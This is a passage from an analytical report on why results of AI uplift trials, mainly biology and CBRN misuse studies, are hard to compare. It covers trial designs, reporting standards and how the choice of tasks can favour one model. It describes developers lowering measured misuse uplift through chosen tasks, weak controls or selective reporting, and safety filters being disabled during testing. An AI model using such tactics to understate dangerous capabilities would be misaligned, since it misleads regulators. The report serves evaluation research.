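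Written materials can leave out what motivated the participants. In the Maryland experiment with the more detailed procedure, the researchers wanted to know how often reviewers reported defects that were not real. In interviews afterwards, they learned that many of the students had expected their grade to depend on how many real defects they found, and so had reported anything that looked doubtful. This made the count of false alarms useless as a measure of the reading method. A second team using the same documents with unpaid volunteers could have got a very different count.

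Participants may also abandon their assigned method. In another Maryland study, the researchers taught half of a class to learn a software framework from its structure and the other half to learn it from worked examples. *Building Knowledge through Families of Software Studies* reports that all the students ended up using some form of the example-based method. Researchers who checked only the assignments would have thought they were comparing two methods. In an uplift trial, people in the AI group might similarly ignore the model, or use it only after they get stuck.

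Personal contact can fill some of these gaps. The International Software Engineering Research Network, founded in 1993, exchanged visitors and held annual meetings to help members replicate one another's work. But a second team that learns everything from the first may also pick up its mistakes. Rival AI developers would also have less reason than university researchers to explain what went wrong in their trials.

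### Learning from different results

Disagreement between replications can be useful. If two teams use the same task, scoring and method but get different results, they can look for the cause in the people or the setting. Basili and colleagues arrived at their hypothesis about experience this way, and no single experiment on defect-based reading would have suggested it.

For this to work, teams must record the right facts about participants, but they may not know in advance which facts matter. In the first study of perspective-based reading, the researchers asked reviewers how many years they had spent as designers, testers or users. None of these was significantly related to the number of defects they found. Experience with requirements documents mattered more, since the reviewers who had used their old technique longest had the most trouble switching.

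Published reports often leave out basic details. Of the 113 experiments in the survey by Sjøberg and colleagues, 14 reported nothing about the participants, and the field had no agreed list of what to record. If two such reports disagreed, readers might have no way to find out why. Results can also differ by chance, particularly in small experiments, so even a convincing explanation for a disagreement needs a further experiment to test it.

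A scientist can treat the first disagreement as a clue and run that experiment, but a regulator who must decide whether one model gives more dangerous help than another may not have time to.

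## What makes two uplift results comparable

Suppose one developer reports that its model doubled novices' success rate on a task, and another reports that its model tripled it. To conclude that the second model helps more, a reader must assume that both trials used the same task, that the two numbers are on the same scale, and that the models caused the difference between the results. A regulator mostly cares about the third assumption, which can be false even when the first two are true.

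Two teams can use the same task and still report results on different scales. If both hand out the same broken spreadsheet, one might count the people who repaired it while the other counts the errors each person corrected. Trials with different tasks can also share a scale, since the success rates of any trial's two groups can be expressed as a risk ratio. A common scale lets readers chart the results together, but it doesn't explain why they differ.

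The claim about the models is the hardest to establish because random assignment works only inside a trial. Nobody assigns people at random to one team's trial or the other's. If a is the success rate with AI, c is the rate in the control group, and the numbers stand for the two trials, then:

difference in uplift = (a₁ − c₁) − (a₂ − c₂)

Subtracting each trial's control rate corrects for more skilled participants or an easier task only if uplift doesn't depend on skill or difficulty, and it often does. Suppose 80% of accountants can repair a spreadsheet alone and 90% can with a chatbot, while for librarians the figures are 40% and 60%. The same chatbot on the same spreadsheet then has an uplift of 10 percentage points in a trial of accountants and 20 in a trial of librarians.

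### What has to match

A difference between two results reflects only the models if the trials match on everything else that affects uplift. That includes at least eight things:

- The task, including its instructions and starting materials as well as its goal.
- The control condition. Paskov and colleagues heard of some control groups that had access to human experts or other software.
- The participants. Their knowledge of the subject affects what they can do alone and whether they notice a model's mistakes.
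- Their experience with AI. One of the interviewees expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use AI.
- The time allowed. A longer trial may let the control group catch up, or let the AI group get further.
- Elicitation. Two groups can have the same model but different tools, prompts or training.
- Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Some teams switch these off.
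- Scoring. This covers what counts as success, who judges it, and how large a difference a team requires before it reports uplift.

Some of these can change during a trial. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity study had noticed that a public model was refusing more requests than before, although its name had not changed. If that happens halfway through a trial, even the early and late participants in that one trial are not using the same system.

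### Two trials from February 2026

Two biology trials published in the same month had similar aims and used AI models of about the same age, but their results differed greatly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the materials were harmless and the tasks were biologically unconnected. The team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. It told participants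 what to achieve but left them to find a method and choose materials themselves. The staff who measured the results didn't know whose work it was.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without AI (6.6%), for a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, a large handicap or no effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks were much harder than it expected.

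Results for the separate tasks show the same conflict between differences and ratios as the two spreadsheet trials. At growing cells, 55.3% of the control group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, a difference of 13.6 points and a risk ratio of 1.25. At measuring an RNA sample, the difference was only 3.8 points, but the risk ratio was 1.58 because so few people in either group succeeded. Neither result was statistically significant.

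Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. The model allows for differences in people's skill and assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks are related, so it moves each task's estimate towards the average. For a typical task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, it gives 1.32, compared with 0.79 from the simple count. The estimate can therefore be above or below 1 depending on the analysis, even with the same people, tasks and AI.

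A count of partial progress also favoured AI. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. That figure alone would give a reader quite a different impression of the trial than the 0.79 alone.

The other trial, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, took place entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes eight sets of tasks. Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds worked through six sets of questions, many of them multiple choice. Another 47, who had studied science or technology and could program, worked on longer problems from the other two sets. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest problem. The AI group could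 choose among several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the control group had internet access.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and they did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues had results from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. But the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes, which makes this result less impressive.

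### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from the scale. The 4.16 and its interval are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than the chances themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the ratio of the success rates is nearer to 3.5. If control accuracy is 5%, the interval for that ratio is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, and its lower end just overlaps with Active Site's pooled range. Converting the other way also narrows the gap, since Active Site's risk ratio of 1.25 for growing cells becomes an odds ratio of 1.79. The two studies still suggest effects of different sizes, but setting 4.16 beside 0.79 exaggerates the difference.

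The obvious explanation for the rest is that AI helps more with questions on a screen than with work at a laboratory bench. Some evidence supports this. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, and both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This also means that internet access, the control condition in both trials, was probably a stronger control in the laboratory trial, where it gave novices many demonstrations to copy. It offers less help with difficult questions written so that a quick search won't answer them.

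*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computational and laboratory studies. It suggests that future trials separately measure how well people find information, plan, solve problems, carry out physical work and recover from failure. That would help show which of these AI affects, but the two February trials also differed in ways unrelated to the kind of work involved.

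Several of these differences could have made Scale AI's figure larger:

- Half of Active Site's participants were from biological fields. The ten people who answered most of Scale AI's questions had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, so they had less to fall back on without AI.
- Some of Scale AI's participants had experience of testing language models or writing prompts. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in the use of AI.
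- Active Site's participants had up to 156 hours and could attempt each task as often as they liked. This gave the control group far more opportunity to learn by trial and error.
- Scale AI supplied Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report, and participants used it in 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although much of the work was visual.
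- A participant who copied a correct answer from a model got full marks from Scale AI. In the laboratory, people still had to carry out the advice, and Active Site gave no credit in its main outcome for a good start.

Other differences would have made Scale AI's figure smaller, so they cannot explain why it was larger. Active Site used models with their safety filters off, whereas the models sometimes refused requests from Scale AI's participants. Active Site also blocked AI tools on its devices and network, and only four of its 76 controls reported using AI to help them study. Scale AI logged the use of models on its own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere, and any cheating by the control group would have raised its scores.

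The studies also assigned people to groups differently. Scale AI had its ten question-answerers alternate between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but the assignment isn't random, and what someone learned from a model on one question could help them with a later one.

One of Scale AI's results counts against a simple division between screen-based and laboratory trials. On the longest virology problem, the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, so there was no sign of uplift. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting it. If they are right, changing the starting materials can remove uplift, an effect that might otherwise be attributed to a change of setting. But the evidence is weak, because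 the organisers also left a required section out of the participants' instructions and had to drop three of the ten scoring criteria for one part.

There is only one trial of each kind, and the two differ in many other ways, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap is due to task type. Neither trial provides a ranking of the models. Participants could switch between products from several companies, so each result is for a changing collection of models that is now more than a year old.

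### Other trials of misuse

The other published studies are no easier to compare. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Amazon, complain in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that studies differ in how they define a non-expert, which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats they cover, and how they score plans.

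Early trials mostly tested written work. In a trial OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 people answered questions about biological threats, half with GPT-4 and the internet and half with the internet alone. The gains with AI were not statistically significant, although a critic argued that OpenAI's correction for testing several outcomes was too strict. Gupta and colleagues summarise a RAND study from the same year, in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks with or without an AI model from 2023. The plans made with the model were not significantly more or less viable than those made without it.

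*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another trial, run by Meta, in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. Meta loaded hundreds of relevant scientific papers into the AI system, so the teams that used it had help from those papers as well as from the model. Meta found no significant uplift.

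Anthropic reports uplift trials in its system cards, which it publishes alongside new models. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Such trials usually test one model at a time, so their results are at least about a particular model. But developers' reports often omit details needed for a comparison. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues asked of model reports in general, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

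The Amazon trial, published in July 2026, is much larger. Its 527 participants wrote attack plans in one of the four CBRN fields. One group used a pre-release AI model and another used a conventional search engine. A third group wrote plans with the search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI. Amazon reported what it called material uplift only in the radiological field.

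| Trial | Design and sample | Control | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Random assignment; 100 people | Internet | Written answers about biological threats | No significant uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | Random assignment; 15 teams | Internet | Viability of attack plans | No significant difference |
| Meta, 2024 | Teams of two; six hours | No Llama 3 | Performance in planning an attack | No significant uplift |
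| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices; usually one model at a time | No Claude model | Plans to acquire a biological weapon | Notable uplift |
| Active Site, 2026 | Random assignment; 153 novices; eight weeks | Internet | Completion of three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; risk ratio 0.79 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Mixed design; 57 novices; up to 13 hours | Internet | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 |
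| Amazon, 2026 | Three groups; 527 non-experts | Internet | Experts' ratings of attack plans | Material uplift in one field of four |

Models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2025, but the trials changed as well, so the table is not a reliable history of models going from no help to a good deal of help. The Amazon study used the most recent models in the table and found material uplift in only one field, while the largest ratio comes from the study with the most exam-like tasks.

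### What identical tasks would leave unsettled

Amazon's trial is a better test of how much tasks matter, because one team ran the whole trial with one model and one set of rules. The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise a plan they had written alone. Changing the field was enough to change whether the team found a material improvement, which supports the premise that differences between tasks make results hard to compare.

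The test is imperfect because the participants, technical experts and some entry requirements differed between fields. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological fields needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, but the nuclear field had no minimum. The nuclear scenario also had a budget ten times as large.

In the same trial, writing a plan with AI and revising a plan with AI had statistically significant effects in opposite directions in at least one field. The scenario, model and scoring were identical, and only the point at which people got the model differed. Some of this may come from the design. No group revised its plans without AI, so the effect of the new tool can't be separated from the effect of a second day's work, as in the experiments on reading software documents. But two teams using the same task from a repository could easily introduce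 the model at these different points and report opposite findings.

Safeguards can also change a result even when the task stays the same. After the first round of tests, Amazon gave the model further safety training and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the tests under the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. If one developer tests its model before such changes and another tests its model after them, the comparison reflects the stage of development more than the underlying models.

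Participants' skill at using AI may matter even more. On a molecular biology test in Scale AI's study, models alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253, so the novices evidently didn't get the best available help. A second team could use the same questions and models and report a much higher score if its participants were better at using AI or more willing to trust it. Repeating a trial later creates the same problem, because the public is becoming more familiar with AI. One expert in the interview study thought even the same people would perform differently six months later.

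Teams also use different rules to decide whether they have found uplift, so one team could report uplift and another none from the same data. Among the people who attended nearly all of Active Site's sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at growing cells. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, was 0.025. That counts as significant under Active Site's rule, which did not correct for testing several tasks. Amazon used a correction that in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Applying it to Active Site's four secondary tasks would raise the p-value to 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

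A repository entry could specify such a rule and how to measure success. That isn't always enough, because tasks often need adjustment once people attempt them. Active Site lowered the success threshold for one task because the materials it had supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. It made this change after the study ended but before it knew which participants had used AI. A later team that followed the original plan would be running a harder task under the same name.

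The safest way to compare two models is for one team to test both at once, but a small trial may still not show which gives more help. Suppose two groups of ten people attempt the same task, each group using a different model, and nobody knows which model they have. With the first model, nine people score nothing and one scores 5, an average of 0.5. With the second, eight score nothing and two score 30, an average of 6. The second model looks far better on average, but most people scored nothing with either, and two unusually able participants could have produced the whole difference.

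The evidence therefore supports only a modest version of the premise that tasks are a main reason results can't be compared. Different tasks alone can spoil a comparison, as Amazon's results by field suggest, but no published trial shows that they account for most of the problem, and there isn't enough evidence to put a percentage on their share. Of the eight things that have to match, a repository could supply two, the task and the scoring rule. It could prescribe two more, the time limit and the control condition, but every team would have to enforce them. The participants, their experience with AI, the elicitation and the safeguards would still depend on whom a team could recruit and what access the developer allowed. Any of these could plausibly change a result by as much as the differences between models that a regulator would want to detect.

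## What a task's metadata can record

If each task came with a good description and each team recorded how it had used the task, a repository could show readers when two teams had recruited different people or given them different training in AI. It couldn't prevent those differences. This is a smaller benefit than the one in the second premise, which is that common tasks with good descriptions would stop differences between tasks from spoiling comparisons.

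A task's metadata can record its field, difficulty, steps, scoring rule and version, and how long people take to complete it. For each run of the task, metadata can record details such as the model version, tools, safeguards, participants and control condition. Metadata can also cover the task's history, including who has used it and whether its answers have leaked.

Mixing these up can mislead people. In the library trial, 40% of the control group repaired the spreadsheet. A repository might list that figure as the task's difficulty without mentioning that the participants rarely used spreadsheets. A later team that recruited accountants would then expect far too many failures.

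The closest published standards cover reports on tests and trials, not repositories. They still show which facts specialists think a reader needs.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for how developers describe benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities in the reports they publish with new models. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for giving all the recommended detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the criteria with three model reports from spring 2025, which were published before the standard existed.

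Many of the criteria concern the task, so a repository could store this information once for everyone. It includes the capability and threat the test relates to, the number of questions, the scoring method, who wrote the marking scheme and how well the markers agreed. If the test has an AI agent carry out a long job, the report should also give the number of subtasks or another measure of the job's size.

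STREAM also covers tasks that developers change without renaming. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that they would be harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but the new scores are not comparable with scores on the original. STREAM requires developers to explain such changes and, if they used only some of the questions, to say how they chose them.

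For each run, developers should record the exact model version, the safeguards in place, any attempts to get around them, and the prompts and tools. This would cover elicitation and safeguards, two of the things that must be the same across trials for a difference in results to reflect only the models.

McCaslin and colleagues write that their STREAM criteria are not sufficient for uplift studies, but they add provisional advice in an appendix, based on interviews with people who have run such studies. They recommend that teams explain how they chose and designed the task, whether they consulted experts, how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave and how they kept people to their assigned groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore overstates slightly when it describes STREAM as explicitly excluding randomised trials.

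The interviews also show that a short label can hide a lot about a trial. Two control groups with "internet access" could have quite different help, because search engines now include AI and some teams try to limit the control group to something like "2023 level online resources", a phrase from Anthropic. Participants in a laboratory may also share equipment, so that one person's mistake ruins another's work. A reader who knows only the number of participants would then overestimate how much independent evidence the trial provides.

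### The 2026 guidelines for trials

The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover much of what STREAM leaves out. Three of them are the most relevant to comparing results.

Under Guideline 5, teams should make their results easy to combine by using consistent effect measures and publishing averages, standard deviations, group sizes and exact p-values. This would almost completely solve the problem of scale. For example, anyone can calculate the odds ratio (2.25), the difference and the risk ratio from the counts in the library trial. A team that publishes its counts can't make its result look bigger or smaller by quoting only one of these figures.

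Guideline 18 covers consistent scoring only within a trial. Under it, teams should mark work done with and without AI by the same rules, fix those rules before they collect data, and report both versions of the analysis if they have to change the rules. Two teams could do all this and still mark the same spreadsheet differently. Guideline 22 would help more, because under it teams should share their instructions, marking schemes, AI prompts and data, with a record of every version. A second team could then use the first team's rules, although it wouldn't have to.

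Other guidelines call for data on participants' expertise and experience with AI, measured before the team assigns participants to groups, and for logs that show whether people kept to their assigned condition. The table compares the main items that the two standards call for.

| | McCaslin and colleagues (benchmark criteria) | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
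|---|---|---|
| **Task:** purpose | Capability and threat, with reasons why the test suits them | Expected route from AI use to the outcome |
| **Task:** scoring | Method, origin of the marking scheme, agreement between markers | Same rules for both groups, agreement between markers |
| **Task:** difficulty | Human scores, or another point of comparison | Pilot checks for tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails |
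| **Task:** human time | Time allowed for people who took the test | Start and finish times, active and idle time |
| **Run:** model | Version, safeguards, prompts, tools | Fixed version, shared prompts, record of use |
| **Run:** people | Number, qualifications, recruitment | Expertise, AI experience, eligibility rules |
| **Run:** control condition | None, since benchmarks have no control group | What the control group uses, and why |
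| **History:** changes | Departures from the designer's method | Version history of data and materials |
| **History:** past users and leaks | No criterion | No guideline |

The last row is a serious gap for a repository. Benchmark and trial reports usually describe one occasion, so their authors have little reason to list everyone who has used a task before. The trial guidelines suggest excluding participants with prior exposure, but this suggestion doesn't cover a model's exposure. Their discussion of contamination is about AI use in the control group. The traffic-light rating that Shepperd and colleagues proposed for software data sets comes closer to a record of a task's history, since it would depend partly on whether others could reproduce results from the data.

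Nobody yet knows whether following the guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* improves trials. The paper acknowledges that its framework has had no systematic community review, pilot or empirical test. It also warns against adopting only some of the guidelines, because they depend on one another. For example, planning to compare beginners with experts is of little use if the trial has too few of either. A repository would probably lead to this kind of partial adoption, because it would adopt the guidelines on materials and scoring and leave the rest to each team.

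Even complete records would not be enough to correct for the differences between trials. With many trials, statisticians could estimate how much each difference usually matters and adjust for it. But the earlier comparison of misuse studies includes only seven trials, too few to separate the effects of the eight or more things besides the model that can differ between trials. For now, metadata is mostly useful for identifying unreliable comparisons.

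### Difficulty and time

A task's difficulty and completion time depend on who attempts it and under what conditions. STREAM therefore calls for human scores to be reported with the participants' qualifications and the time they had. A listed difficulty is hard to use without those details.

Estimates made before a trial can be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues planned Active Site's laboratory trial around success rates far higher than those they observed. A companion study surveyed subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who were less optimistic than the planners. They forecast that 12% of people with only the internet and 27% of people with AI would complete the three central tasks. Both figures were still too high, and the forecasters, like the planners, wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate.

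The measured rate is better evidence than the forecasts, but it is imprecise. Five successes among 76 controls are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 15%. A later team would need a very different trial for a 3% rate than for a 15% rate.

A recorded time limit can be just as misleading. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, but Hong and colleagues released the tasks at different points, so participants had less time for some than for others. An entry that gave "eight weeks" as the time limit for each task would be wrong. Hong and colleagues list the staggered release as a limitation and note that the design makes it hard to draw causal conclusions about individual tasks. Another team would want such conclusions before borrowing a single task from the set.

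Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a more systematic way to estimate the difficulty of benchmark tasks. It estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* and found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about what newer models can do that older ones couldn't. Other tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks.

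The method would be hard to apply to uplift trials because it needs many test-takers who attempt overlapping sets of questions. That is easy to arrange with models but expensive with people who need weeks for each task. A task's difficulty for a model alone is also a poor substitute for its difficulty for a person using a model, who may ask the wrong question or ignore a good answer. But the finding suggests that any record of difficulty should have a date, because a task that distinguished between the models of 2025 may not distinguish between those of 2026.

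### What a second look at Active Site's records found

Metadata can also be precise but wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the records of Active Site's trial, which had found no significant uplift on its main outcome. They wanted to know where participants with AI had gone wrong. The models might have given good advice that novices lacked the practical skill to carry out, or the advice might have been bad.

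One task had two stages. Participants first chose materials from a stock and a suitable method for combining them, which they could do entirely at a computer. They then did the practical work in the laboratory. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of those as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task. On these figures, most of the people who chose correctly failed at the practical work.

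However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct. The code recorded these requests, but success depended on which materials people used. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore read the participants' laboratory notebooks and recoded each person by the materials and method in their final attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong materials, including the four originally coded as wrong. Another four had used the right materials with the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded at the practical stage.

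| | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Went wrong in choosing materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Could have succeeded at the practical stage | 56 | 29 |
| Did not succeed at that stage | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at that stage | 21% | 41% |

This changes the explanation of the result considerably. Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't complete the task seemed to have failed at the practical stage. After the recoding, only 17 had failed there, and the other 31 had gone wrong at a stage where a chatbot should have been most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift.

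The 41% is not a reliable estimate of how novices would do with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 29 who chose well may also have been more careful or able. If so, the others would have done worse than 41% even with the right materials.

The recoding also doesn't change the trial's estimate of uplift, because the same 12 people succeeded. These figures come only from the AI group. If people in the control group chose the wrong materials just as often, bad advice from the models could explain why the AI group failed but not why it did no better than the control group.

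Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the 2025 models with models from 2026. The older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones don't, including recommending the wrong materials and method. They also handled poor prompts much less well, which matters because novices often don't know what information to give. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that a new trial with better models could find greater uplift. That seems likely, although better advice leads to uplift only if people follow it and can do the practical work. At the least, it would be a mistake to apply the 2025 result to newer models just because the task has the same name.

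A repository with the original coding would have recorded 56 correct out of 60 for this step, which is plausible but misleading. A more detailed list of steps would not have helped, because the mistake was in what counted as success. A precise definition, such as "requested the correct materials, with or without others", might have alerted a careful reader. But Rodriguez and colleagues needed the participants' notebooks and requests to correct the figures, and the conversations to examine the models' advice.

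Under the 2026 guidelines, teams should collect chat logs and share data on individual participants, with identifying details removed. Some of this may be too sensitive to publish in full, but a repository that kept only summaries would make this kind of correction impossible. Corrections are likely to be common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research on social and behavioural science in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study but only 34% closely matched its numbers. A regulator comparing two uplift figures needs the numbers to be reproducible too.

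### Whether a task represents the real threat

Suppose a repository contains two spreadsheet tasks. Each takes an hour and has four steps, a clear scoring rule and a 60% failure rate among novices. One involves correcting formulas, and the other noticing that somebody has entered the wrong loans. The descriptions show that the tasks differ, and a reader might guess that the second is closer to real bookkeeping. To check that guess, someone would have to compare people's scores on both tasks with how well they keep real books.

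*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. Its example is a biology paper that claims a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster. Readers could learn from a full description of the test that it measured the amount of protein, but they would need another experiment to learn why the amount had fallen.

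In weapons research, the other experiment is usually too dangerous to run. STREAM asks developers to explain why a test is a suitable measure of a capability and to note its main limitations, which gives critics something to examine. But a developer can earn full marks for clearly explaining a bad choice. McCaslin and colleagues note that the standard as a whole assesses reporting, not the quality of the test.

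The practitioners interviewed found it difficult to design an uplift task that was a good proxy, and to tell how good a proxy it was. Many thought planning an attack on paper was a highly doubtful substitute for carrying one out. In laboratory tasks, a harmless material may not behave like the dangerous one, and a trial may have equipment for only one of several methods a real attacker could use. A team can test a whole process with few instructions or study one step closely, but it rarely has the resources to do both.

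Metadata can record each of these choices but can't show how much they matter, because that depends on how an attacker would fare outside the trial. Similarly, researchers think the "difficult" biology tasks in the study by Ellison and colleagues are relevant to real-world risks, but models' improved scores on those tasks don't show whether the researchers are right.

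## How the choice of tasks can favour one model

Nobody can easily tell which of several proxy tasks best represents a real threat, so a developer has some freedom to pick the one that suits its interests. The third premise is that a shared task repository would reduce this freedom.

A developer benefits from high uplift in a productivity trial, because it makes the product look useful, and from low uplift in a misuse trial, because it helps the developer argue that the model is safe to release. A choice of tasks favours a model if it moves the result further in the direction the developer wants than a fair sample of relevant tasks would. This can happen unintentionally, since a team may write tasks about the things it has already thought about.

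Low uplift is also easier to produce than high uplift, which requires the model to help people. A team can show no gain by setting a task that hardly anyone can finish, or by recruiting too few people to detect a difference. Active Site's laboratory tasks were too hard by accident, and its team said so, but another team could set such tasks on purpose.

Choosing tasks is one of four ways to tilt a trial, and a repository would affect some of them more than others:

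| Choice | How it could lower measured uplift | What a repository could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Pick one that almost everyone fails, with or without AI | Limit the choice to listed tasks |
| Results to report | Run three trials and publish the lowest figure | Nothing, unless it also keeps a record of trials |
| Comparison | Give the control group expert help | Prescribe a control condition |
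| Elicitation | Give participants little training or a weak version of the tools | Ask teams to record what they did |

### Choosing data sets that suit a method

Machine learning researchers can measure how much the choice of data sets matters by running every method on every data set, then working out what a paper would have reported if it had used only some of the data sets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) did this with 13 forecasting methods and 13 data sets. Papers in the field typically use about four data sets. By choosing which four to use, a researcher could have made any one of six methods come first, and any one of ten finish in the top three. Using six data sets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The paper counts an unlucky random selection as cherry-picking too, so its figures don't measure how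 often researchers cherry-pick deliberately.

The choice of tasks can't make every model come first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) examined the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. The 70 possible sets of four tests produced only six different winners. But almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed with one another, so the choice of tasks matters a lot when models have similar scores, as the leading AI models often do.

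*The Benchmark Lottery* also offers some support for the third premise. In fields without well-established benchmarks, such as recommender systems, researchers have more freedom to choose tests that fit their own models. Uplift research currently lacks well-established benchmarks too.

Even with a shared collection, researchers can make a method look better than it is by choosing which tasks to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a worthless method and a collection of 85 data sets. The data sets are series of measurements, such as heartbeats, that a program has to sort into classes. A standard approach is to measure the distance between two series point by point. The collection's maintainers devised a "new" method that discarded the first quarter of every series and then did the same thing. They wrote a mock report with real results from 20 of the data sets,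 and the new method won on all 20. On the full 85, it won by at least one percentage point on 19 and lost or drew on 66, and on one medical data set its error rate was 23 points higher.

The maintainers quote papers that used only 22 or 48 of the data sets without explaining why. They don't accuse anyone of cheating, and they praise a team that explained it had chosen 17 small data sets because its method was slow. They complain that an outsider has essentially no way to tell a fair selection from a biased one.

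Uplift researchers can't cherry-pick in the same way. The owner of a program can run it on 85 data sets and discard the embarrassing results, but a trial with people is too expensive to repeat on dozens of tasks. The developer would have to guess beforehand which tasks will suit it. It could guess better by running small pilots or letting the model attempt the tasks alone. A repository would help it even more if the metadata that lets readers compare trials included each task's past results, because a developer that wanted low uplift could look up the tasks on which AI had made little difference.

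### Three tasks out of twelve

Take two models that tie over a repository of 12 productivity tasks. On six tasks, model A's uplift is 10 points higher than model B's, and on the other six it is 10 points lower. A team that can afford only three tasks has 220 ways to choose them:

| Tasks chosen | Number of ways | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Three that suit A | 20 | A ahead by 10 points |
| Two that suit A, one that suits B | 90 | A ahead by 3.3 points |
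| One that suits A, two that suit B | 90 | B ahead by 3.3 points |
| Three that suit B | 20 | B ahead by 10 points |

Half of the possible selections of tasks favour A and half favour the other model, so none shows that the two are tied overall. If the team picks the tasks at random, there is a one in 11 chance that A wins every task. A's developer can guarantee that result if it knows which tasks suit its model and can choose freely.

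A larger repository makes this worse. With 24 tasks divided in the same way, there are 220 ways to choose three tasks that A wins. A's developer could even run a trial with 12 tasks, as many as the smaller repository contains, and A would win all of them, which most readers would find very convincing.

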